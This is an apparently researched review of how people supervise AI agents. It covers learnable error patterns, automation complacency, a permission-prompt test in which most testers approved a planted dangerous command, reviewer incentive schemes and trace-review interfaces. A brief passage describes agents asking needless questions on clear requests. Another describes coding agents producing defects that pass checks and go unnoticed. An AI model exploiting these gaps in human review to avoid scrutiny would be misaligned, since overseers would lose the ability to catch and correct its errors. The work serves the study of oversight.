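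1. Developers can make agents more predictable.
2. Supervisors learn the pattern in an agent's behaviour.
3. Once they have learned it, they spend less attention on each task.
4. The catch rate doesn't fall when they do.
5. The attention saved is worth more than any capability lost.

For premise 1, the agent has to be predictable in a way that a supervisor can use, which consistent results alone don't guarantee.

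Premise 2 also requires time that the example left out, because the manager first has to discover the gift-card problem. If the manager was already reading 90 of every hundred conversations, this takes little extra time. Otherwise, the manager may have to review hundreds of conversations before finding a pattern. The pattern may also change when the developer updates the model. To notice a change, the manager could keep reading a tenth of the other 80 conversations, which would add 48 minutes for every hundred refunds.

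Premises 3 and 4 together amount to the claim that monitoring cost falls, but premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. The obvious cause is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a manager who has learned to read only the gift-card conversations might start skimming those too.

Premise 5 matters because a predictable agent may be less capable. Suppose the shop can get an agent with a recognisable error pattern only by choosing an older model, which makes five more errors in every hundred refunds. If each extra error takes an hour to fix, the older model adds 300 minutes of work and saves 420. If it made eight extra errors instead of five, it would add 480 minutes, and the shop would be better off with the less predictable agent.

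## Evidence that predictable errors reduce a supervisor's effort

People can learn where an AI system tends to fail if the pattern is simple, and they spend less effort correcting mistakes they can anticipate. Experiments support both claims, though most used games rather than modern agents. There is much less evidence that people also spend less time watching the system.

### Learning when an AI system fails

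Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game set on a factory line to find out what makes an error pattern learnable. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

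Pressing "compute" is like a supervisor's check. It avoids any error but wastes four cents if Marvin was right. With these payoffs, a player should accept the advice only on objects where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One player learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made another mistake on a red one. The player made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds, then worked out that colour didn't matter and made the best choice from then on.

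Players learned simple rules more easily. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

Bansal and colleagues then made the rule less dependable. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, although at 70% they found it harder to know when to trust Marvin. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of those that didn't, players barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice even late in the game.

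Failure to learn may not fully explain this. With errors on 15% of the "safe" objects, accepting Marvin's advice on one of them earned an average of only one cent instead of four, so even players who had worked out the rule had little reason to stop checking. Similarly, knowing about the gift-card refunds saved the shop manager few reviews when half the errors were elsewhere.

The game probably overstates how well people learn such patterns at work. Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn the rule. The players also got feedback after every decision, whereas a shop manager finds out whether a refund was right only by checking it or when a customer complains.

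### Correcting errors that lean one way

*Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of whether predictable errors save effort. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. A software agent moved the crosshair, but only the player could fire. The player could take over the aiming at any time.

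The researchers built two accurate agents, which hit about 70% of the missiles when they played alone, and two poor agents, which hit about 30%. The agents in each pair were equally accurate but made different errors. One agent's aim was off in random directions. The other's aim also varied, but it was consistently biased in one direction, such as above and to the right of the target.

Each player worked with every agent for three 90-second rounds. Missiles appeared every four seconds in the easiest round and every second in the hardest. The researchers recorded how long the player controlled the crosshair. Players also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and their trust in the agent from 1 to 11.

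| | Accurate, biased | Accurate, random | Poor, biased | Poor, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the player spent aiming, per round | 5.3 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 24.2 seconds | 27.7 seconds |
| Workload | 9.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Missiles destroyed | 82% | 72% | 60% | 58% |
| Trust | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With the accurate agents, a consistent bias halved the time players spent correcting the aim and cut their workload by about a sixth. Players also destroyed more missiles, so they weren't saving effort by letting more errors through. They destroyed about 12 percentage points more missiles with the biased agent than it hit alone, compared with only about two points more for the random agent. This comparison is rough because the agents did their own firing when they played alone.

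With the poor agents, predictable errors saved only 3.5 seconds per round, or about 13%. Without any agent, players destroyed 64% of the missiles, more than with either poor agent, and spent 25.1 seconds aiming. Daronnat and colleagues think the poor agents were so inaccurate that players had trouble noticing how their errors differed. They mark the 3.5-second saving as statistically significant in their results table, but in the text they report a significant difference only for the accurate agents.

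The paper also swaps the labels of the accurate and poor agents in one passage. The same passage has the same error in the experiment's first publication, *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (2020). The figures here follow the labels in the paper's results tables, which match the list of agents in Daronnat's thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2021).

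### Why a bias is easier to correct

When an agent always aims too high and too far right, the player knows in advance to move the crosshair down and left. If the agent's errors are random, the player has to see where the crosshair lands and work out which way it is off before moving it.

A simple formula shows how much this can help. If an agent's errors combine a constant bias with random scatter, then

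typical miss² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose an agent's typical error is 50 pixels, combining a 40-pixel bias with 30 pixels of scatter. A player who knows the bias can correct for it, which leaves a typical error of 30 pixels. If another agent's 50-pixel error is all scatter, the player can't correct any of it in advance. In the missile game, a shot destroyed anything within 45 pixels, so correcting the bias would turn the first agent's typical miss into a hit.

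The player can also learn the bias quickly by averaging the errors they have seen. After *n* shots, their estimate is typically off by the scatter divided by √*n*. With 30 pixels of scatter, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 pixels after nine shots.

Daronnat and colleagues inferred from the higher scores and shorter corrections that players could compensate better, but they didn't directly test whether players corrected the aim in advance. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes clearer examples of people planning around an AI system's errors. In a simulated battle, the researchers planted hidden conditions that made the AI system stop attacking. For example, it stopped if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this used their own units to lure enemies out of that corner,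 which prevented the failure.

A manager who knows that the refund agent mishandles gift cards might similarly plan ahead by sending those orders to a person from the start. But a bias as constant as the one in the missile game would rarely need a supervisor. If the agent always refunded $5 too much, a programmer could have the software subtract $5. The predictable errors that people still have to handle are more likely to resemble Marvin's, where the supervisor knows which cases to check but still has to work out the right answer.

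Supervisors at work would also learn much more slowly than the players did. About 157 missiles appeared during a player's three rounds with each agent, which took four and a half minutes in total. An accurate agent would miss about 47 of them by itself, so the player could plainly see dozens of errors on the screen. A refund agent that gets one refund in ten wrong would have to handle about 470 refunds to make as many errors, and a manager who takes six minutes to review each refund would need 47 hours to find them.

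Telling supervisors about the pattern could save much of that time. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. Daronnat and colleagues cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which telling people about an agent's errors helped them trust it appropriately and perform better. But too much detail about the errors quickly overloaded them.

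### Less correcting doesn't mean less watching

Daronnat and colleagues measured how long players spent aiming, not watching the agent. Players had to fire every shot themselves, so they needed to keep watching even when the agent aimed well. They were more like a supervisor who approves every action than one who reviews a sample afterwards. The researchers suggest future studies also record how long people monitor an agent without correcting it.

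The drop in workload suggests that predictable errors made the game less tiring, but players rated the whole task, including aiming and firing, so their ratings don't show how much of the drop came from easier monitoring. The sessions were also too short to show whether people would stop paying attention over hours or days, as they did in experiments where a machine's reliability stayed constant.

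*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a field study that observed 21 railway signallers, separates monitoring from intervening. The signallers worked with software that sets the routes for trains, and all had at least five years' experience with it. The software doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signallers have to predict its choices. They can override it by setting a route themselves first, or by switching it off for a section of track.

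A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening. They also rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers on the same workstation and grouped them by whether they intervened a little, a moderate amount or a lot.

Signallers who intervened little were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Those who intervened often were more likely to call it very unpredictable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought the system was, and they differed on only one statement about its reliability. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between the groups.

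This doesn't show that reliability matters less than understanding, because all the signallers used the same type of system. The study could compare their opinions of its reliability but not the effect of changing that reliability. It also doesn't show that understanding caused people to intervene less. Signallers who intervened less often may have felt that they understood the system because it gave them little trouble.

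The comparisons also included only 19 people, eight in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. Comparing 19 statements across three activities would produce about three statistically significant differences by chance at the usual threshold. Balfe and colleagues found nine, so chance could explain some of them but probably not all. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another, at the same workstation and with trains running smoothly both times.

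The study gives less support to the idea that understanding reduces monitoring. Signallers who monitored a lot gave much the same answers as those who monitored little. There is some evidence for it, since signallers who spent more time on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading, were more likely to find the system easy to understand. But even these experienced operators kept checking, and none of them left their workstation for as long as three minutes.

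People don't necessarily watch a machine less when it fails less often. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tracked the eyes of 96 people as they monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They spread their attention about equally across all three. The study varied how often the displays failed, not how learnable their errors were, so it doesn't directly test predictability. But it shows that supervisors may not change where they look, even when a difference between machines could help them save attention.

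Understanding a system can also make people less careful. Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, gave 48 people different descriptions of an AI writing assistant and asked them to write a cover letter with it. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People told how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than people told what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Knowing how a system works may not help a supervisor who hasn't learned where it fails.

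### Experiments with language-model agents

A direct test would compare the effort needed to monitor two equally accurate agents, only one of which had a recognisable error pattern. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with language-model agents. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) found little prior research comparing different patterns of errors, even for AI systems in general.

The closest experiment on error patterns, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), studied whether people would use an AI tool, not how they would supervise it. The 577 participants saw ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if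 it succeeded.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but it did not differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complex ones. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable and put people off more. They think both patterns were about equally easy to notice, because both depended on task difficulty. They suggest that future experiments should also vary how easily people can learn the pattern.

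Another recent experiment measured supervision, but it varied how visible the errors were rather than how predictable they were. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they did on the computer and whether they found the defect. People readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks and felt confident in the result.

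The same method could test predictability if the silent defects always appeared in one kind of task. People who learned to inspect that kind of task closely might find more defects without reading all the code. A predictable pattern wouldn't save much effort if people mostly waited for a check to fail.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) comes closer to changing an agent's behaviour and measuring the effect on supervision. On 82–93% of requests that were already clear, the models asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when there was only one. Changing the models' behaviour reduced the number of interventions. But a rule-based program, not a person, decided when to intervene. Human annotators broadly agreed with its decisions, but the study didn't measure how much effort real supervisors would have saved.

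There is also evidence that AI systems with about the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. A more learnable error pattern could produce this kind of difference, but the comparison doesn't show that predictability was the cause.

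## Evidence that steady automation makes supervisors stop looking

The fourth premise is that supervisors who give an agent less attention still catch the same share of its errors. This held in Daronnat's missile game, but the players there had to keep watching to fire. People who can look elsewhere often miss a machine's failures. In the best-known experiment on this, people missed more failures when the machine failed at a steady rate than when the rate varied.

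### A machine that fails at a constant rate

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored four gauges, though a computer did most of the monitoring.

A pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge 16 times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers told people to focus on the other two tasks, but warned them that the computer would miss some faults, which they had to catch.

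For one group, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions.

In the first block, the two groups caught similar shares of the computer's misses. From the second block on, the group whose automation varied in reliability did significantly better than the group whose automation was constant. Its catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched off the automation to simulate a total breakdown. The constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

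Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had spotted faults about equally well when they monitored the gauges without the computer's help. They also reacted equally fast, and they steered and managed fuel equally well.

To the researchers' surprise, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did not catch a larger share of those missed faults than people whose computer missed two, so frequent failures alone didn't keep people alert. But the experiment divided 24 people among four schedules, so it could have detected only a large difference between the two constant reliability levels.

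The researchers attribute this to "premature cognitive commitment", an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and if the device keeps behaving the same way, they stop questioning that view. Changes in the device's reliability keep them from forming a fixed view. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced the effect of varying reliability in a computer model that learns from experience, so ordinary learning may be enough to explain it. The model also reproduced the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the person.

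*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. When people had three tasks to do, those whose automation had constant reliability became substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

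A developer who writes code while three agents run is in a riskier position than a manager who sets aside an hour just to read refund conversations. Most supervisors who benefit from a predictable agent will also be doing other work, because freeing attention for that work is the reason to reduce monitoring.

### What the supervisors couldn't learn

The constant machine was predictable only in that its failure rate was steady. After an hour with it, a person could guess that it would miss two faults in the next ten minutes, but not which two. A steady failure rate isn't one of the five kinds of predictability a shop manager might want, and even the erratic refund agent has one, because it has a 10% chance of failing on any task.

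The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learnable error pattern makes people careless. Researchers could test that by having the computer miss faults on only one gauge at first. People could learn to watch that gauge closely and mostly ignore the other three. Late in the session, the computer would miss a fault on one of those three, and the researchers would check whether anyone noticed.

The result is still relevant to an agent with a learnable pattern, because few patterns cover every error. In the earlier example, nine of the agent's ten errors were in the 20 gift-card refunds, and the tenth was somewhere in the other 80. For those 80 refunds, the manager is in the same position as the people with the constant machine, because failures are rare, come at a steady rate, and have nothing to distinguish them from the correct refunds.

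### When looking less is reasonable

To call this lapse complacency, researchers need a standard for how often people should have checked, which is hard to set. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions also require that the lack of checking leads to failures.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers used the term "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several tasks can't look everywhere at once, so even the best way of dividing attention will miss some failures. In their view, a person is complacent only if they look less often than is optimal.

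A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. On the gauges, a fault that the computer missed stayed visible for 10 seconds. If one glance is enough to spot it, a person who looks every 10 seconds will catch every fault, and one who looks every 20 seconds will catch about half, however often the computer fails.

But the value of each glance does depend on how often the computer fails. Looking every ten seconds takes 60 glances per block, which catch seven faults with the less reliable computer (about one per nine glances) and two with the more reliable one (one per 30). Whether catching one fault is worth 30 glances depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much the glances interfere with the other tasks.

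*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the optimal monitoring rate in this kind of simulation by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention. In the model, the best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Compared with that strategy, people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they were growing complacent.

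Neglecting the gauges is harder to defend as a sensible trade-off in the 1992 results. The constant group did no better at steering or managing fuel than the group that caught more faults, so it gained nothing measurable from the neglect.

In a review of earlier work, Merritt and colleagues report that eye tracking confirms that people who miss a machine's errors tend to look at it less. But looking isn't always enough. When researchers in two studies moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, people still missed errors.

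The objection matters for the fourth premise because the catch rate can fall even when a supervisor behaves sensibly. A manager who decides that small refunds with a 1% error rate aren't worth reading may be right, and isn't complacent, but will miss more of the agent's errors than before.

### Wandering minds and long waits

Attention also fades for reasons unrelated to what people have learned about the machine. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 volunteers to supervise a simulated drone for about 50 minutes on each of two days. The drone's autopilot steered around obstacles, but it turned the wrong way at 40% of them on one day and 7% on the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about what the volunteer had just been thinking.

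The share of answers describing thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The researchers found no more mind-wandering with the reliable autopilot, though they had expected it and people trusted that autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9). Time spent watching seemed to matter more than how well the autopilot performed. The volunteers were new to the task, and the researchers point out that complacency may take much longer to develop.

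Although their minds wandered, the volunteers caught 92% of the reliable autopilot's errors and 87% of the unreliable one's. (Gouraud and colleagues give these figures the other way round, but they also report 23 detected errors for the reliable autopilot, which made only five.) Supervising the autopilot was the volunteers' only job, so the high catch rates fit the 1993 result. An orange circle also appeared when the drone got too close to an obstacle, but no such warning appears when a refund goes to the wrong card.

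People watching an autopilot also reacted more slowly to its major changes the longer they had waited for them, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026). The 12 participants watched for 90 minutes and judged whether each change followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart.

People's eyes also moved around the display less after a long wait, and less as the session went on. Ficarella and colleagues used other signs, such as blinking and how wide the eyes were open, to tell these two effects apart. They interpret the first as disengagement and the second as falling vigilance. A shorter shift might help with vigilance, but a supervisor whose agent rarely needs help will have long waits even at the start of a shift.

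Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested how well people notice a single failure. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. They were much worse at detecting the failure when the automation was about as reliable as real equipment, and their monitoring declined as they gained experience with the system.

This seems to conflict with the 1992 finding that the level of reliability made no difference. That was probably because both machines in the experiment were unreliable. Even the better one missed one fault in eight, so people were regularly reminded that it could fail. The supervisor of a good agent may go weeks without such a reminder.

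*The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that people cannot maintain perfect vigilance under any conditions. If so, making an agent predictable can help by shortening the time someone has to concentrate, but a person will not watch an agent attentively all day, however well it behaves.

### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment on supervising an AI agent, which used permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing harmful ran.

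Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic reviewer, a separate program that checks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. They seem to have learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless, although they may also have been tired. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

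The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. If all testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have refused it about 179 times instead of 143. More than four-fifths of testers approved the command even when it came after few prompts. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

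Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified, and plans may need changing more often. Still, people are willing to say no to an agent when the decision is substantial.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The company also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automatic reviewer refused in the experiment, and a reviewer could catch most harmful commands by refusing nearly everything.

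More importantly for the fourth premise, the experiment didn't vary how predictable the agent was. Every tester saw a run of routine prompts with one dangerous command at an arbitrary point. A future experiment could compare this with an agent whose dangerous commands always came in the same situation, such as when it was cleaning up old files. Testers who learned this pattern might read those prompts carefully and click through the rest. The experiment could also include a dangerous command in a different situation to see how many testers missed it.

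### Why a better agent makes checking harder to pay for

Even a supervisor with perfect concentration may have little reason to check an agent that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a shop pays someone to review refunds. The shop can see whether each refund turns out to be correct, but not whether the reviewer read the conversation, so it pays a bonus *B* for every correct refund. Let *c* be the time and effort the reviewer needs to check a refund, *e* the agent's error rate, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches.

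If the reviewer approves everything unread, a refund is correct with probability 1 − *e*. If the reviewer checks it, the probability rises to 1 − *e* + *ed*. Checking therefore adds *B* × *e* × *d* to the reviewer's expected pay. This covers the cost of checking only if

*B* ≥ *c* / (*e* × *d*)

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2 and catches 80% of errors:

| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct refund | Checks per error caught |
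|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 12.5 |
| 5% | $50 | 25 |
| 1% | $250 | 125 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | 1,250 |

The shop has to pay the bonus on almost every refund, because most are correct whether or not anyone has read them. At a 1% error rate, it would pay about $249.50 per refund to get $2 worth of checking.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational company might delay adopting better AI, or do without human review and accept occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable system because that would keep its reviewers engaged.

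A more sophisticated bonus doesn't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the final work is correct, it has to grow without limit as the agent's error rate, *e*, approaches zero. This holds even if the employer spot-checks a random sample or compares reviewers with one another. With a simple bonus, pay has to rise at least in proportion to 1/*e*, so a tenfold drop in the error rate requires at least a tenfold rise in pay. The minimum they prove for more complicated schemes rises more slowly, but still without limit.

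The proof assumes pay can't fall below zero. If the shop could fine reviewers for bad refunds, the problem would mostly disappear. At a 1% error rate, the fine would have to be $250, but a reviewer who checked every refund would lose only 50 cents per refund on average. A wage of $2.50 per refund would cover both the work and the fines, and the same wage would be enough at any error rate. But few people would take a job that paid $2.50 per refund and fined them $250 for each mistake they missed.

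The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that they know the agent's error rate. Many people take pride in careful work, although Knowledge at Wharton doubts professional norms are enough when AI rarely fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies what happens when workers misjudge how good the AI is. In the refund example, a reviewer who believed the error rate was half its true value would need twice the bonus.

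Some evidence suggests that people put in less effort when an AI system is better. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged job applicants' mathematical ability. According to that description, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The description comes from a popular book, which Collins discusses critically, and the experiment varied the AI's quality, not its predictability.

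The same formula applies to an owner who checks refunds in person and needs no bonus. At a 1% error rate, the owner has to make 125 checks to catch one error, which costs $250 in time. Unless a bad refund costs the shop more than that, the owner is better off not checking every refund. Looking less is then the right decision, as Moray and Inagaki argued it could be.

### Uneven reliability

Bastani and Cachon argue, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, that companies benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Reviewers can then concentrate on the weak ones. This is an economic argument for AI whose pattern of errors people can learn.

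The gift-card example shows how large the effect could be. The 20 gift-card refunds have a 45% error rate, so a bonus of $5.56 is enough. The shop would pay about $101 in bonuses, and the reviewer would catch about seven errors. If the ten errors were spread evenly, the reviewer would have to check 90 refunds to catch seven, at a bonus of $25 each, which would cost about $2,205.

The other 80 refunds contain only one error, so a reviewer would need a $200 bonus to check them. The shop saves money by leaving them unread. If the agent's errors later moved to a different kind of refund, such as after an update, the reviewer would have no financial reason to look for them.

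*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a model by Guan and colleagues in which the machine that is most accurate on its own may not give the best overall result under human supervision, because people respond to it differently.

### Planted errors

A shop could also pay reviewers only for the errors they catch. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer would need $250 per caught error but would catch an error in only 0.8% of checks, so the average cost would be $2 per refund. The weakness is that the reviewer would do an average of 125 checks for each payment.

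Yin and colleagues propose making the payments more frequent by planting errors. The employer deliberately gives the reviewer some work in which the AI's answer is wrong, and pays a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. If a share *s* of the refunds contain planted errors, the bonus has to be at least

*c* / (*s* × *d*)

The formula no longer includes the agent's own error rate. If 5% of the refunds contain planted errors, the bonus is $50. Reviewers earn it on 4% of their checks, so the average cost is again $2 per refund, however good the agent becomes.

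The scheme works only if reviewers can't pick out the planted errors without checking the work. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make these errors. An employer can alter the AI's correct answers, which is easy to do in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise the alterations if they don't resemble the AI's usual mistakes. The employer can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look natural but require a supply of them. Reviewers can suspect that particular errors are planted, as long as they can't be certain.

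Planted errors might also help with the psychological problems, since they would shorten the wait between errors. A manager could plant some among the 80 refunds that seem safe based on the error pattern, to give the reviewer a reason to keep checking them. But if 5% of the refunds contained planted errors and the agent's own error rate was 1%, reviewers would find about five planted errors for every real one.

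Yin and colleagues combined their scheme with a method for choosing which items people should label, and tested the combination in simulations using data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins. It cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the results don't show whether real people would stay attentive.

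## Whether readable traces make review cheaper

Reviewers skip checks partly because each check takes time. A clearer trace could make each check quicker, which would save attention even when nobody can predict where the agent will fail.

Developers can train models to write solutions that people find easier to check. The tools in this section instead change what the reviewer sees, without changing the agent.

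### What a reviewer does with a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times in a year.

The answer is a single sum of money. To check it, a reviewer has to work out what a correct answer requires, such as the right ages and four visits. Ticket prices also vary by day and are different for Washington residents, but the request doesn't include dates or where the family lives.

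The reviewer then has to find the steps that determined the answer, which here are the ones where the agent got its prices. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. The agents took 12 steps on average, but only three contained evidence a reviewer would need. The others were things like scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Finally, the reviewer has to check the agent's claims against the evidence, for instance by confirming that the aquarium's website lists the price the agent used.

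People often skip some of this work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, several of whom reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted code once it passed its tests. One skimmed the agent's reasons and its changes, and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This developer was checking the agent's claims against each other rather than against evidence. A few were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line.

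### Small errors in long traces

In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI.

People working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations, not counting runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

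Participants found the traces long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back to a trace they hadn't checked immediately. Several looked at the trace only if the final answer seemed odd. This is a poor way to catch an estimated ticket price, because the total still looks plausible.

### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run:

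- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- **Citation:** a short written justification with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. They could also open the full trace.

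| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Total review time per wrong answer identified | 25 minutes | 19 minutes | 20 minutes |

The flowchart, which showed the agent's process most prominently, did worst at exposing errors. The specification did best, but people also spent a third longer on it and went back to the full trace more often. It took about as much time per error found as the citation design. The specification may have helped mainly by getting people to check more, which raises the share of errors caught without reducing the time needed to find each one.

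These comparisons are rough. Each design came with different tasks, and the times include thinking aloud and typing answers.

### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new interface that attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

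The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = (difference in averages / pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9))

*N* is the total number of observations. The last term shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

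When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard interface and 230 with the new one, or about 15% less time. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of −41 seconds is −0.67 standard deviations. Correcting for the small sample of 26 observations gives −0.65, a medium effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time.

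Across all the answers, the average time fell by only 5%, from 233 to 221 seconds. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18) because people rejected two right answers with the standard interface and none with the new one. They identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

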